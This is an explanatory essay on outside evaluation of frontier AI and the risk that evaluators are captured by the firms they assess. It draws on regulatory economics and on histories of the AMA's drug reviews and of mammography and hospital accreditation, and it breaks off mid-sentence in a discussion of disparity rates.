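# Independent evaluation of AI systems and the risk of capture by the firms assessed

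## What outside evaluation is and how an evaluator can be captured

Outside evaluation of AI is the testing, auditing or review of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by an organisation that does not belong to that company. It matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them, because their developers know far more about them than governments, customers or the public do. Other industries have long had the same imbalance of knowledge, and governments have often relied on private bodies to reduce it. Medical societies have judged drugs, accreditation organisations have inspected hospitals, and accountants have checked company accounts. Some of these bodies stayed impartial for decades, but others came to favour the firms they were judging, often without being bribed.

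An evaluator is any outside body that tests, audits or reviews the products or practices of a company, here called the assessed firm. Capture usually means a lasting bias in an evaluator's judgment towards the interests of the firms it assesses.

### Testing, verifying, auditing, accrediting

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon. An evaluator can test the model by giving it questions and tasks and measuring what it does. The evaluator can also verify what the developer has said. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. A verifier might check that the developer ran the weapons tests it describes, and ran them on the version it is about to release.

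An audit is a wider check, in which the auditor works systematically through an organisation's activities, records and technology to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out one narrow form, a review of whether a company is complying with its own safety framework, the rules it has written for managing the risks of its models. A company can pass such a review with a weak framework. It can also break its own rules and still have a model that does well on every test, so a good result on one kind of check is weak evidence about the others.

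Accreditation is a judgment about the evaluator. An accreditation body certifies that a laboratory or audit firm meets a standard, and the certificate sometimes has legal effect. (In health care the word also covers certifying the clinic or hospital itself.)

### Why regulators use outside bodies

The most obvious reason agencies use private evaluators is a shortage of inspectors. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012) reports that 9.1 million shipments of food entered the United States in 2006 and that the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of them, a little over one per cent. Private evaluators add inspectors at little cost to the agency, because the assessed firm usually pays. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, examined programmes of this kind for imported food, children's products,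 medical devices and telecommunications equipment. According to its report, *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), regulated firms generally choose the evaluator as well as pay it.

Expertise is another reason to use private evaluators. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, private certifiers typically know particular products and their commercial use better than government staff do, and agencies often copy private standards into their own rules. In AI, this gap is hard to fix by hiring, because an agency on civil-service pay has to compete for specialists with the developers it wants to oversee. Private evaluators can also act faster, since they can rewrite a test without waiting for a legislature. *Regulatory Markets* describes a "pacing" problem, the lag between innovation in industry laboratories and rule-making by politicians and bureaucracies.

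None of this normally transfers legal power. The outside body does technical work, and the agency relies on the result when it enforces the law. ACUS concludes that the agency stays responsible for the outcome and has to oversee the programme, a new job that McAllister calls "auditing the auditors". But an agency that lacks the expertise to judge the product may also be unable to judge the evaluator.

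### From access to report

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before the developer releases it publicly or uses it internally. It starts with a contract that specifies which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, and which risks the evaluator will examine. Brundage and colleagues write that when non-public information is involved, these contracts are one-off agreements whose terms outsiders rarely see, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

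The next step is access, which limits everything after it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) or the probabilities behind each choice of word. De facto white-box access lets the evaluator run any analysis but not copy the model's parameters, and white-box access is full access.

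Black-box access is enough for red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model break its own rules. An evaluator can find a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour, much more easily if they can also measure how small changes in the input or the parameters alter the output. Even deeper access lets an evaluator train the model a little further and check whether it stays safe. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. That may be a little harsh, since they accept that such tests have found real risks. Brundage and colleagues also report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

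The evaluator then runs its tests and interprets the results. Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, because if the testers find no dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the testers may have had too little time and access to bring it out. Finally, the evaluator writes a report. The developer typically sees a draft, corrects factual errors and asks for the removal of confidential material. The public may get the full text, a summary, a redacted version or nothing.

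### Two theories of capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Unlike private firms, the state can coerce, and Stigler listed four things an industry may want from this power: subsidies, control over entry by rivals, restraints on substitutes, and price-fixing. Voters would reject most of these favours in a direct and informed vote, but they seldom get one. Each consumer also loses too little to organise, while producers are few, well informed and have a lot at stake. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign money and later employment among the ways producers obtain what they want.

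Stigler's best-known evidence concerns lorries. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and railways wanted tight limits because lorries were taking their short-haul trade. Stigler found looser limits in states with more lorries on farms, longer average rail hauls (where lorries were weaker competitors) and better roads. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

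This is good evidence that industry interests shape rules. It is weaker evidence for Stigler's "as a rule", and the road-quality result is also consistent with ordinary public concern about damage to highways. According to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, Stigler overclaims in his most famous line. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. In his account, industries also want control over entry, so a captured evaluator need not be lenient. Large developers could benefit from a strict and expensive evaluation that smaller rivals cannot afford.

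Stigler was writing about legislatures and agencies, whereas an evaluator sits between the regulator and the firm. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986) sets out the standard model of that position. It has three parties: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. For AI, the principal is the regulator or the public, the agent is the developer, and the supervisor is the evaluator.

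Tirole gives the example of a factory where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner cannot tell which. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner pays the engineer a flat wage and nobody else can pay the engineer, the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner then learns all that the engineer knows for the price of that wage, and can set the worker's pay by the number of faults.

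If the worker and the engineer can make private deals, every fault the engineer leaves out of the report saves the worker some pay, which the two can split. The engineer therefore under-reports whatever reward the owner offers, the report carries no information, and the owner does better not to hire an engineer. Tirole acknowledges that this case is extreme. It depends on the owner never observing anything connected with true quality. If such evidence appears later, the owner can tie the engineer's reward to it, and supervision is worth paying for again. A back-check, in which someone else repeats part of an evaluation to see whether the first result was true, deliberately creates this kind of evidence.

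Tirole expected the private deals to involve favours more often than money. He also thought that long relationships help sustain these deals, and he explained consulting firms and mobile corps of civil servants partly as ways of keeping relationships short. His evidence was fairly thin. He called some of it "casual empiricism" and took some from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. Still, the logic applies even more strongly to an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the assessed firm (the agent) chooses its evaluator (the supervisor) and pays it openly.

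### The channels

Fees can sway an evaluator mainly because it expects more of them from the same client. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that auditors bid below cost for a new client and recover the money in later years, once they know the client's books. The client can then put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave, because the auditor is counting on those later profits. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, called the argument mechanistic and objected that nobody had shown that auditors learn in this way. The objection seems fair but not decisive, since any profitable repeat contract gives the client the same leverage. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, reach a similar result for bond-rating agencies, which in their model are more prone to inflate ratings for large or repeat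 customers.

Letting a firm choose its evaluator can distort results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose that each of three evaluators has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious fault, that their errors are independent, and that the firm may publish whichever report it likes. The chance that at least one of them passes the faulty product is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Bolton and colleagues call this shopping. In the bond market they describe, the issuer pays only for a rating it publishes.

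An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. A harsh report may lead to less time with the next model or shallower access to it, and an organisation set up to test frontier models can do little without them. Control over publication also gives the developer influence. A redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from the report, can legitimately protect trade secrets and dangerous technical detail. But it also lets the developer remove embarrassing findings, and readers usually cannot tell why a passage was redacted.

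An evaluator can also be captured through its individual staff. Staff who hope to join a developer have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and those who came from one may still hold its shares and so benefit from a smooth release. Cooling-off periods, which require a gap before a person may move between an evaluator and a firm it assesses, are meant to reduce these conflicts. Personal ties are harder to write rules for. The Smith School of Business describes a study in which experienced auditors had to judge accounting adjustments while their client was in merger talks. Some were asked only to bear the talks in mind, while others were told that the client wanted further changes waived and that their own future with it depended on the merger. The researchers concluded that client pressure influenced even auditors with long experience.

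The last channel requires no motive to favour the firm. An evaluator short of time may borrow the developer's test questions, thresholds and account of what could go wrong, and then it also misses whatever the developer overlooked. If this becomes a habit, the evaluator's judgment favours the firm, just as it would if someone had paid for it.

### A condition for honest reporting

Some of this fits into a small calculation. An evaluator has found that a model fails the standard. It can say so, or it can give a false pass, a favourable finding on something that in fact fails. Let p be the chance that someone discovers a false pass and L the evaluator's loss if they do. Let V be the value of keeping the client, and q the added chance of losing that client after an adverse report. ("Added" because some clients leave anyway. If one in ten leaves after a pass and six in ten after a failure, q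 is 0.5.) An evaluator that weighs only these costs reports honestly if

p × L ≥ q × V

In an invented case, V is $3 million, q is 0.5 and L is $10 million. An adverse report costs the evaluator $1.5 million on average, so p must be at least 0.15 for honest reporting to cost no more than dishonest reporting. If the developer brings four such contracts, V is $12 million and p must be at least 0.6. If V stays at $3 million but L is only $1 million, no value of p is high enough, because even certain discovery would cost less than the $1.5 million an adverse report costs on average.

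A regulator can raise p directly by repeating a random sample of evaluations. If one false pass in twenty would come to light anyway, and these back-checks catch every false pass they cover, repeating 11 per cent of evaluations raises p from 0.05 to just over 0.15, which is enough in the first case.

It can also bring q down. If the client cannot choose its evaluator, q is zero and the condition holds at any p, even if the client still pays, though if p is also zero the evaluator has no financial reason to prefer the truth. Smith School of Business' *A Modest Proposal for Auditor Independence* would have a securities regulator appoint a new auditor for three to five years at companies with clear reporting problems. The auditor would set its own fee and report problems directly to the regulator, and the company would pay the bill. On this arithmetic, the power to withdraw the money matters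 more than where it comes from. Jobs and shares belong on the right-hand side as a separate term. If they make a pass worth $1 million to the evaluator's staff, and the staff act on it, the threshold in the first case rises to 0.25, and it is still 0.1 when a regulator assigns the evaluator.

Bolton and colleagues derive a similar condition. In their model, the agency earns nothing from a bad rating because the issuer declines to buy it, so in effect q is one and V is the fee. The agency tells the truth if the fee is below its expected loss of reputation and inflates the rating if the fee is above it. Investors catch a lie only when the investment defaults. If the agency's private signal is right 80 per cent of the time and bad investments default 20 per cent of the time, p is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. For AI, p could be much lower, since a dangerous ability may go unused for years or cause harm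 that nobody traces to the model.

The loss L depends on who the evaluator is. DeAngelo argued that a large audit firm has more to lose from exposure because its other clients might all leave, and she treated those clients as a kind of bond for good behaviour. An evaluator with two or three developers as its whole market has a small bond and very valuable clients, which is the worst combination. There is some evidence that L can outweigh V. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) looked at individual audit offices and found that, among financially distressed companies, larger clients were more likely to get a going-concern report, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive. If fees alone drove auditors' decisions, larger clients would be less likely to get one. One reading is that a big client's collapse damages an auditor more than losing that client's business would.

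### Outside the formula

The condition assumes the evaluator already knows that the product fails. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability of discovering a breach and reporting it, and p, L, q and V affect only the reporting. An evaluator that detects 40 per cent of failures and reports every one is honest but still passes 60 per cent of the bad products. Penalties do little to fix this. They may even do harm if nobody can tell an honest miss from a lie, because an evaluator that fears punishment can protect itself by failing sound products, and the formula has no term for that harm. Bolton and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme.

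An evaluator may also deliberately avoid finding problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop looking, as opposed to one who looks and then misreports. In AI testing, an evaluator might agree to a scope that leaves out questions awkward for the firm.

Unconscious bias is probably the formula's most serious omission. The formula describes an evaluator deciding whether to lie, but most evaluators who go wrong may never consider lying. *Contingent economic rents* reports an experiment with 73 partners from four of the then Big Five accounting firms. The researchers varied whether the auditor had bid low to win the client and whether the client also bought other services. Having money at stake strengthened the partners' wish to keep the client, and they then read the evidence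 more favourably before reaching any decision. The American accounting profession holds that auditors can feel such pressure and still judge without bias, and the courts have assumed the same. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* disputes this. If the article is right, raising p and L will deter evaluators who would knowingly lie but do rather little about sincere ones, and removing the client's power to choose its evaluator looks better than any penalty.

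The formula is also wrong in the other direction. Many people report what they find even when it costs them money, out of professional pride or because staying silent would cause terrible harm. An arrangement that fails the formula's test may still work for a while because of them.

### Six questions

ACUS sorts the safeguards for outside evaluators into rules on accreditation, selection, performance and reporting, with agency oversight on top. Adding money and consequences gives six questions to put to any arrangement, whether it deals with drugs, hospitals or AI models:

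1. Who chooses the evaluator? This largely fixes q.
2. Who pays, and does the payment depend on the result or on being hired again?
3. What may the evaluator see, and for how long?
4. Who controls publication, including redactions and delays?
5. Who checks the evaluator's work? Without back-checks, p depends on accidents and leaks.
6. What follows an adverse finding, and what follows a false pass? An adverse finding that changes nothing protects nobody, and a false pass that costs the evaluator nothing sets L to zero.

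## The American Medical Association's review of drugs, 1905 to 1955

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of American doctors, reviewed drugs from 1905 to 1955. When it started, federal law did not require most American-made medicines to be checked before sale. (Vaccines and antitoxins were an exception, because a 1902 act required their makers to hold a federal licence.) A 1906 act prohibited adulteration and false labels. But manufacturers did not have to prove a new drug safe until 1938, or effective until 1962, as the historian Tobbell recounts in *Allied Against Reform*. Until 1938, the closest thing to official approval for most drugs was the verdict of an AMA committee. The FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation* describes the scheme as private and voluntary, and says it controlled a substantial part of the drug market for over fifty years.

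The AMA's trustees appointed fifteen members to the committee, called the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Nearly all were chemists, pharmacists or teachers of pharmacy. Its members included George Simmons, editor of the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Simmons (1905), in *Letter from Chicago*, told a fellow editor that the Council was "technically" an advisory committee on JAMA's advertising pages. In practice it would also judge medicines that nobody had offered to advertise, and list the ones it approved in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. The Council dealt with branded medicines sold to doctors for prescribing. A separate AMA bureau later investigated the "patent medicines" sold directly to the public.

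### Ten rules

*The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919), by the Council's secretary, set out the ten rules a medicine had to meet. Its manufacturer had to declare how much of each ingredient it contained (Rule 1) and supply a method for checking this (Rule 2). Other rules required honesty about the product's origin, a label stating the amount of any poison, and disclosure of patents. Rules 3 and 4 excluded most products advertised to the public, including those whose labels named the diseases they treated. Rule 6 dealt with exaggerated claims and Rule 8 with misleading names. Rule 10 excluded medicines that were useless or that mixed drugs for no good reason.

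Puckner defended the rules on composition with the example of Venarsen, a drug that doctors injected into patients' veins. Its maker described it only as an organic arsenic compound, and some doctors thought it was similar to salvarsan, then the new treatment for syphilis. Its arsenic was actually in the form of sodium cacodylate, which Puckner called notoriously inactive. The AMA set up its own laboratory to catch cases like this by checking manufacturers' claims about composition.

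When the Council had objections, it sent them to the manufacturer before publishing them. The manufacturer could meet most of them by disclosing a formula, dropping a claim or changing a name, and the only objection it could not meet was that the drug was worthless. If the manufacturer did not comply, the Council published its reasons in JAMA and again in its annual reports. The Council listed accepted medicines in its book, usually for three years, and then examined them again. The AMA later added a Seal of Acceptance, which it gave to JAMA advertisers whose products had passed.

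The procedure was much better at catching false descriptions than at finding out whether a drug worked. The Council paid for some research on widely used drugs, but Puckner admitted that knowledge of branded drugs was one-sided because it came from manufacturers or from studies they had instigated. In 1919 the Council was still planning a broad study of its own.

### The headache powders

In June 1905, JAMA printed one of the Council's first reports, a chemical analysis of well-known painkillers. The Council's chemists bought the painkillers in sealed packages from shops in different cities, so that no manufacturer could supply a specially prepared sample. At least two chemists examined each product.

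Some of these products were sold as distinct chemical compounds, but all of them were mixtures. Their main ingredient was acetanilid, an ordinary painkiller that any doctor could have prescribed under its own name. It made up 68 per cent of Antikamnia, 57 per cent of Phenalgin, 50 per cent of Ammonol and 43 per cent each of Orangeine and Salacetin. The rest was largely bicarbonate of soda, with some caffeine or ammonium carbonate. The chemists gave the manufacturers the benefit of the doubt by reporting the lowest acetanilid figure that any analyst had obtained. They found ammonium carbonate in some packages of Phenalgin but not in others. Five members of the Council signed the report.

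The Council could do all of this without the manufacturers' cooperation, which evaluators of unreleased AI models need. It could also judge a product's claims from its advertising. In 1914 it refused Agar-lac because the name suggested a mild mixture of agar and lactic ferments, but most of the product's effect came from phenolphthalein, a laxative. The Council's expert found few of the expected bacteria in it and at least two other kinds.

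### Access to the advertising pages

The Council had no legal powers. It relied on JAMA's refusal to carry advertisements for products that failed, and on other journals' willingness to do the same. Michigan's state medical journal, for example, announced that it would not advertise remedies the Council had disapproved. In 1907, California's journal told doctors to be suspicious of anything not on the Council's list. Manufacturers who sold through prescriptions had to reach doctors, and these journals were one of the main ways to do so.

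Other journals were slow to follow. *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905), an article defending the Council, complained that few medical journals had even mentioned the report on acetanilid. *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused the Michigan journal of breaking its own advertising rules. In *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry* (1907), the editor of another journal declined to take advice from the AMA's "Sanhedrim". Puckner worried that the Council published an objection only once, while the manufacturer kept praising the product until doctors had forgotten the report. He reckoned that for every dollar spent on rational medicine, thousands were spent promoting harmful or useless products.

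The Council charged nothing. Fishbein, who had succeeded Simmons as editor, insisted in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that no manufacturer could pay "one cent" towards an examination, and wrote that the money came from the AMA's publications, chiefly JAMA. Since JAMA sold advertising, drug companies did help to fund the Council, but they could not pay for a particular verdict or take their product to a more lenient reviewer. This was much better than having firms pay their own auditors, at least while no single advertiser mattered much to JAMA.

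### "Look for the Union Label"

Critics called the scheme a boycott. *Look for the Union Label* (1907), an attack reprinted from the journal Clinical Medicine, compared the Council's approval to the label that trade unions put on goods made by their members. According to the article, the Council had originally promised that a product's absence from the book would not count against it, but the Council's friends were now telling doctors to distrust any product that was absent. The article added that none of the Council's fifteen members was a practising physician.

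It also reported that of about 250 products accepted so far, only 59 were American, and one company made 23 of those. Eli Lilly, John Wyeth and the Abbott Alkaloidal Company had none accepted. This might be a sign of favouritism, but it could also be because most of the foreign products were synthetic chemicals, and a single chemical with a known formula can satisfy Rules 1 and 2 far more easily than a secret mixture can. Some American firms had also declined to apply.

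Other critics suspected a financial motive but disagreed about what it was. *An Ugly Fight*, written in about 1906, held that doctors wanted to stop patients buying medicines directly because each purchase cost a doctor a prescription fee. *After All, What?!* (1910) suggested that manufacturers had learned that it paid to "stand in" with the AMA, and pointed to the number of advertisements in JAMA.

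The most careful critic had first thought the Council a dangerous mistake but later changed his mind. In *Selections and Abstracts* (1912) he called the project "fundamentally good", but objected that the Council treated careless errors as harshly as fraud and held up useful products for months over names and labels. He thought its standards debatable and wanted each doctor to remain the final judge. He also pointed out that for years much of JAMA's income had come from firms whose products it now condemned.

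Puckner answered that doctors had a duty to know what they were prescribing, and that few knew enough chemistry to check for themselves. He reported that the Council now had to refuse fewer products over their labels, but left open whether manufacturers had foreseen doctors' resentment or were responding to a federal law that made them responsible for the claims on those labels. He also conceded that the Council refused some medicines of "distinct therapeutic value" because of how their makers advertised them. A doctor who saw only that a product was missing from the book therefore could not tell whether it had been refused because it was worthless or because its maker had exaggerated.

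### Drug advertising and the AMA's income

JAMA earned only $34,000 a year from advertising in 1899, when Simmons took over, according to *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*, an article sympathetic to homeopathy. By about 1906 the journal's total income was a quarter of a million dollars, if *An Ugly Fight* is right. Simmons still kept his distance from the industry, saying that working with drug advertisers was "about the same as Faust trying to make a deal with Mephistopheles".

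The AMA's relationship with drug companies changed after Fishbein took over in 1924. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, which draws on the historian Peter Swenson, reports that drug advertising then paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses. Fishbein campaigned against quackery while cultivating close ties with drug company executives.

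Some of the AMA's rules also brought it money. Its Committee on Foods, a sister body to the Council, required makers of infant formula to advertise only to the medical profession, and formula became one of the most advertised products in JAMA. The Center treats this as selling endorsements. The rule also had a respectable purpose, which was to keep sales pitches away from new mothers. So did the Council's own ban on advertising to the public, which dates from the years when Simmons was fighting the industry. But both rules gave manufacturers a reason to spend more on advertising in medical journals.

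By 1963 the AMA was grossing $10.1 million a year from advertising in its twelve scientific journals and a magazine for the public, according to Ruge, in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*. That is about 300 times JAMA's advertising income in 1899, but the 1963 figure covers more publications and is not adjusted for inflation. The AMA had ended the Seal of Acceptance in 1955, and the 1963 figure alone cannot show whether advertising income jumped after that or was already rising.

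In the condition for honest reporting, V is the value of keeping one client, which for the Council was one manufacturer's advertising. Refusing a single product cost the AMA little. Keeping the whole system of review cost it the advertising of every product that had failed, was still waiting or had never applied, and this cost rose with JAMA's advertising rates. The money could therefore have mattered even if the Council judged every product honestly, because an evaluator in that position has a growing reason to stop evaluating.

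### Why the seal ended

We are inferring that the AMA dropped the seal for this reason. It is documented that the AMA's publications paid for the Council and that drug advertising became steadily more important to the association. Advertising would probably have grown after the Second World War anyway, because companies were launching so many new drugs. The boom may also have made review harder to tolerate. Ruge reports that a new product's sales typically peaked in its second year, so a delay of several months over a label could take up much of its best sales period.

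The AMA's decision to stop taking tobacco and alcohol advertisements from January 1954 is some evidence against a purely financial explanation. TIME's *Out with the Weed* puts the cost at about $115,000 a year and says the main reason was that members disliked taking money from companies that filled their advertisements elsewhere with medical claims. So the AMA would sometimes give up income on principle. But the sum was only about one per cent of its 1963 advertising income, and giving up drug advertising would have cost far more.

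Federal regulation is the most obvious alternative, and Fishbein had predicted in the 1930s that a new law might give consumers the protection they needed. After 1938 the FDA reviewed the safety of new drugs, and the Federal Trade Commission could seek temporary injunctions against false drug advertisements, as its chairman recalled in a speech (FTC, 1961). Neither change replaced the Council's work on claims. Ruge explains that the law exempted advertisements aimed only at doctors if they listed the quantities of ingredients and contained no false statement of a material fact. The FDA did not gain control of prescription drug advertising, or the power to demand proof that a drug worked, until 1962. The agency was also weak, and in 1955, the year the seal ended, a citizens' committee called for its budget to be tripled or quadrupled. Federal law might have made the seal seem less necessary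 to the AMA, but it had not made the seal redundant.

Cost is a plausible reason. By the 1960s the FDA was clearing about eighty new drugs a year. If the Council had accepted eighty products a year and re-examined each one every three years, it would have faced 320 reviews in its tenth year, 240 of them repeats. Its members were mostly professors with other jobs. But the AMA's advertising income was growing fast, so it could have hired more staff.

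The evidence on legal risk is weaker. Critics had used the word "boycott" since 1907, and an organisation that tells journals which products to refuse is open to that charge. The AMA also had reason to take antitrust law seriously, because in 1943 the Supreme Court had upheld its conviction in a case about prepaid medical care. It is therefore likely that the AMA was cautious, but this evidence doesn't show that caution decided the matter.

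Politics may have mattered as much as any of these. By the early 1960s the AMA's leaders saw the drug industry as an ally against government control of medicine, and the chairman of its trustees told Congress that only a patient's own doctor could judge whether a drug worked. The 1912 critic had said much the same, and that view is hard to reconcile with a central seal of approval. People also moved between the AMA and the industry. Tobbell notes that by 1959 Austin Smith, a former editor of JAMA, was president of the manufacturers' association. This alliance is well documented for the years after the seal ended, so it is better evidence of where the AMA was heading than of what its trustees thought in 1955.

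Journals could still screen advertisements one at a time. The New England Journal of Medicine, which belongs to the Massachusetts Medical Society, had a committee for this, although drug advertising covered about $2 million of the journal's nearly $3 million production cost in 1968. The journal's editor, Ingelfinger (1969), argued in *Swinging Copy and Sober Science* that a large journal with many advertisers had little to fear from any one of them. His committee rejected an advertisement that the FDA had allowed, which boasted that the antibiotic ampicillin did not stain children's teeth, because no penicillin does. But when the committee objected to an advertisement calling an expensive antibiotic "unsurpassed" for a throat infection that cheap penicillin treated equally well, Ingelfinger did not support the committee.

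## Accreditation of mammography clinics and hospitals for US regulators

A manufacturer could legally sell a drug without the AMA's seal. Two later American schemes give private accreditors' decisions much more weight. A mammography clinic cannot lawfully operate without accreditation from an approved body. A hospital with the right accreditation can treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, without first passing a government inspection. The mammography scheme appears to have worked fairly well, but hospital accreditors have a worse record. When government inspectors re-examined a sample of accredited hospitals, they found serious problems in about half, and the accreditors had missed most of them.

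### Mammography clinics

A poor-quality mammogram can hide a tumour, and in the 1980s image quality varied a lot between American clinics. The American College of Radiology, a professional society, started a voluntary accreditation programme in 1987. Congress made accreditation compulsory with the Mammography Quality Standards Act of October 1992. From October 1994 clinics needed an FDA certificate, which required accreditation from a private non-profit organisation or state agency that the FDA had approved. AMSER's *Mammography Quality Standards Act and Program*, a catalogue copy of an FDA text, lists three such bodies: the College and the states of Arkansas and Texas. The College is the main one, and it now also works on clinical AI.

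At least once every three years, physicians from the accreditation body review mammograms that the clinic has taken of patients, and they also review a random sample from the clinics they accredit. A medical physicist surveys the clinic every year, according to FDA's *Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) and MQSA Program*. Government inspectors also visit every year to check records, staff qualifications, radiation dose and an X-ray of a phantom, a block of plastic with small fibres, specks and lumps inside. With the phantom that clinics used for film, an image passed if the inspector could see at least four fibres, three groups of specks and three lumps. The inspectors do not judge patients' mammograms, so that review depends on the accreditor.

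The Act bars physicians from reviewing a clinic's images if their relationship with it creates a conflict of interest. It also requires accreditation fees to be reasonable. If a clinic's images are poor but do not put patients at serious risk, the accreditor requires a plan of correction and later checks new images to see whether the plan worked, according to *Accreditation Bodies*, an FDA guide. The FDA assesses the accreditors' resources, records and decisions every year and reports the results to Congress. An accreditor must keep passing these assessments to stay approved.

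These rules mainly cover individual reviewers. The College still judges clinics where its own members work, which could make it lenient or, by Stigler's reasoning about rivals, too strict. A clinic that dislikes the College's decision has few other accreditors to choose from, because a state body accredits only clinics in its own state.

Federal health officials reported in the late 1990s that about 11 per cent of the clinics tested before the Act had failed image-quality tests, and that the figure had since fallen to about 2 per cent. The Act may not account for all of this improvement, because the College's voluntary programme was already running and in 1991 Medicare had begun to pay for screening mammograms and to set standards for the clinics it paid. The figures also measure only image quality, and finding cancers depends on the radiologist reading the image too.

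### Hospitals and deemed status

Medical and hospital associations founded the Joint Commission in 1951 to accredit hospitals. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it gave deemed status to hospitals the Commission had accredited, meaning the law treats them as meeting Medicare's conditions on matters such as nursing, infection control and building safety. A hospital without accreditation can still join Medicare, but a state agency must inspect it first. Most hospitals preferred the Commission. It accredited 82 per cent of American hospitals in 2002, and those hospitals received $98 billion for Medicare services that year, Fox News reported.

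For decades the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had no power to make the Joint Commission change its methods. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, covers a sample of 500 accredited hospitals. State inspectors had found that 157 of them failed to meet Medicare's requirements, and the Commission had failed to identify 123 of those hospitals, or 78 per cent. Congress ended the Commission's special position in 2008, and CMS now has the same authority over it as over its competitors, as GAO later recorded. Nine organisations together now accredit more than 9,000 Medicare providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*.

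Hospitals choose their accreditor and pay its fees, and they can move to a competitor or to the state agency if unhappy. CMS's 2026 rule, *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest*, describes the accreditors' business model as "geared toward retention" of the facilities they accredit. V in the condition for honest reporting is therefore several years of fees from a hospital, and q is well above zero.

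Four of the nine accreditors also sell consulting, which adds to V. The Joint Commission does this through an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources. Consulting services include mock inspections, known as mock surveys, and help with correcting problems found in real ones. A hospital can therefore pay the same organisation to inspect it and to coach it for the inspection. The other five accreditors provide free educational materials. Audit firms have also sold consulting to their clients.

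CMS notes that in most cases an accreditor's board members have interests in or relationships with the facilities it accredits, and that many are senior managers there, such as chief executives. Representative Pete Stark introduced a bill to reduce such conflicts of interest well before the 2004 report, according to Relias Media's *OIG's report on JCAHO likely to stir Congress*. Hospital executives bring useful knowledge to a board and may not interfere in any particular inspection, but they have a stake in how much the accreditor spends on inspectors and how demanding its standards are, and the board can influence both.

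Some of the inspectors have similar ties, because accreditors often hire nurses and doctors who also work elsewhere. CMS recently found two cases in which an inspector worked for a facility that their accreditor was judging. One held an administrative job at a rehabilitation facility while the accreditor was inspecting it, and the accreditor had not told CMS.

Hospitals have also been able to anticipate inspections. Medicare requires inspections to be unannounced so that hospitals cannot bring in extra staff or tidy their records for the day, but some accreditors gave up to an hour's notice or let hospitals name dates to avoid. Others inspected in the same week or month of every three-year cycle.

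### The disparity rate

CMS used to check accreditors' work through validation surveys, in which state inspectors visited a sample of accredited facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's own inspection. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found.

The disparity rate is the percentage of validation surveys in which the accreditor missed at least one serious deficiency. A survey counts as a miss if state inspectors find a "condition-level" deficiency, the accreditor did not cite a comparable one, and it is reasonable to conclude that the problem already existed when the accreditor visited. A condition-level deficiency is one that substantially limits the facility's ability to give adequate care or that harms patients' health and safety.

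The latest pre-pandemic rates, from CMS's *FY 2020 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2021), cover the 2019 fiscal year. They are averages across all the accreditors, not rates for the Joint Commission alone.

| Type of facility | Accredited facilities | Validation surveys | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3,332 | 99 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 466 | 20 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 449 | 13 | 46% |
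| Outpatient surgery centres | 1,803 | 67 | 34% |
| Hospices | 2,458 | 32 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 4,034 | 84 | 8% |

With 99 surveys, the rate for ordinary hospitals has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so its fall from 47 per cent the year before could easily be due to chance. At critical access hospitals, a single survey changes the rate by almost eight points.

The table makes home health accreditors look five times as good as hospital accreditors, but this is misleading. The disparity rate is the product of two other numbers:

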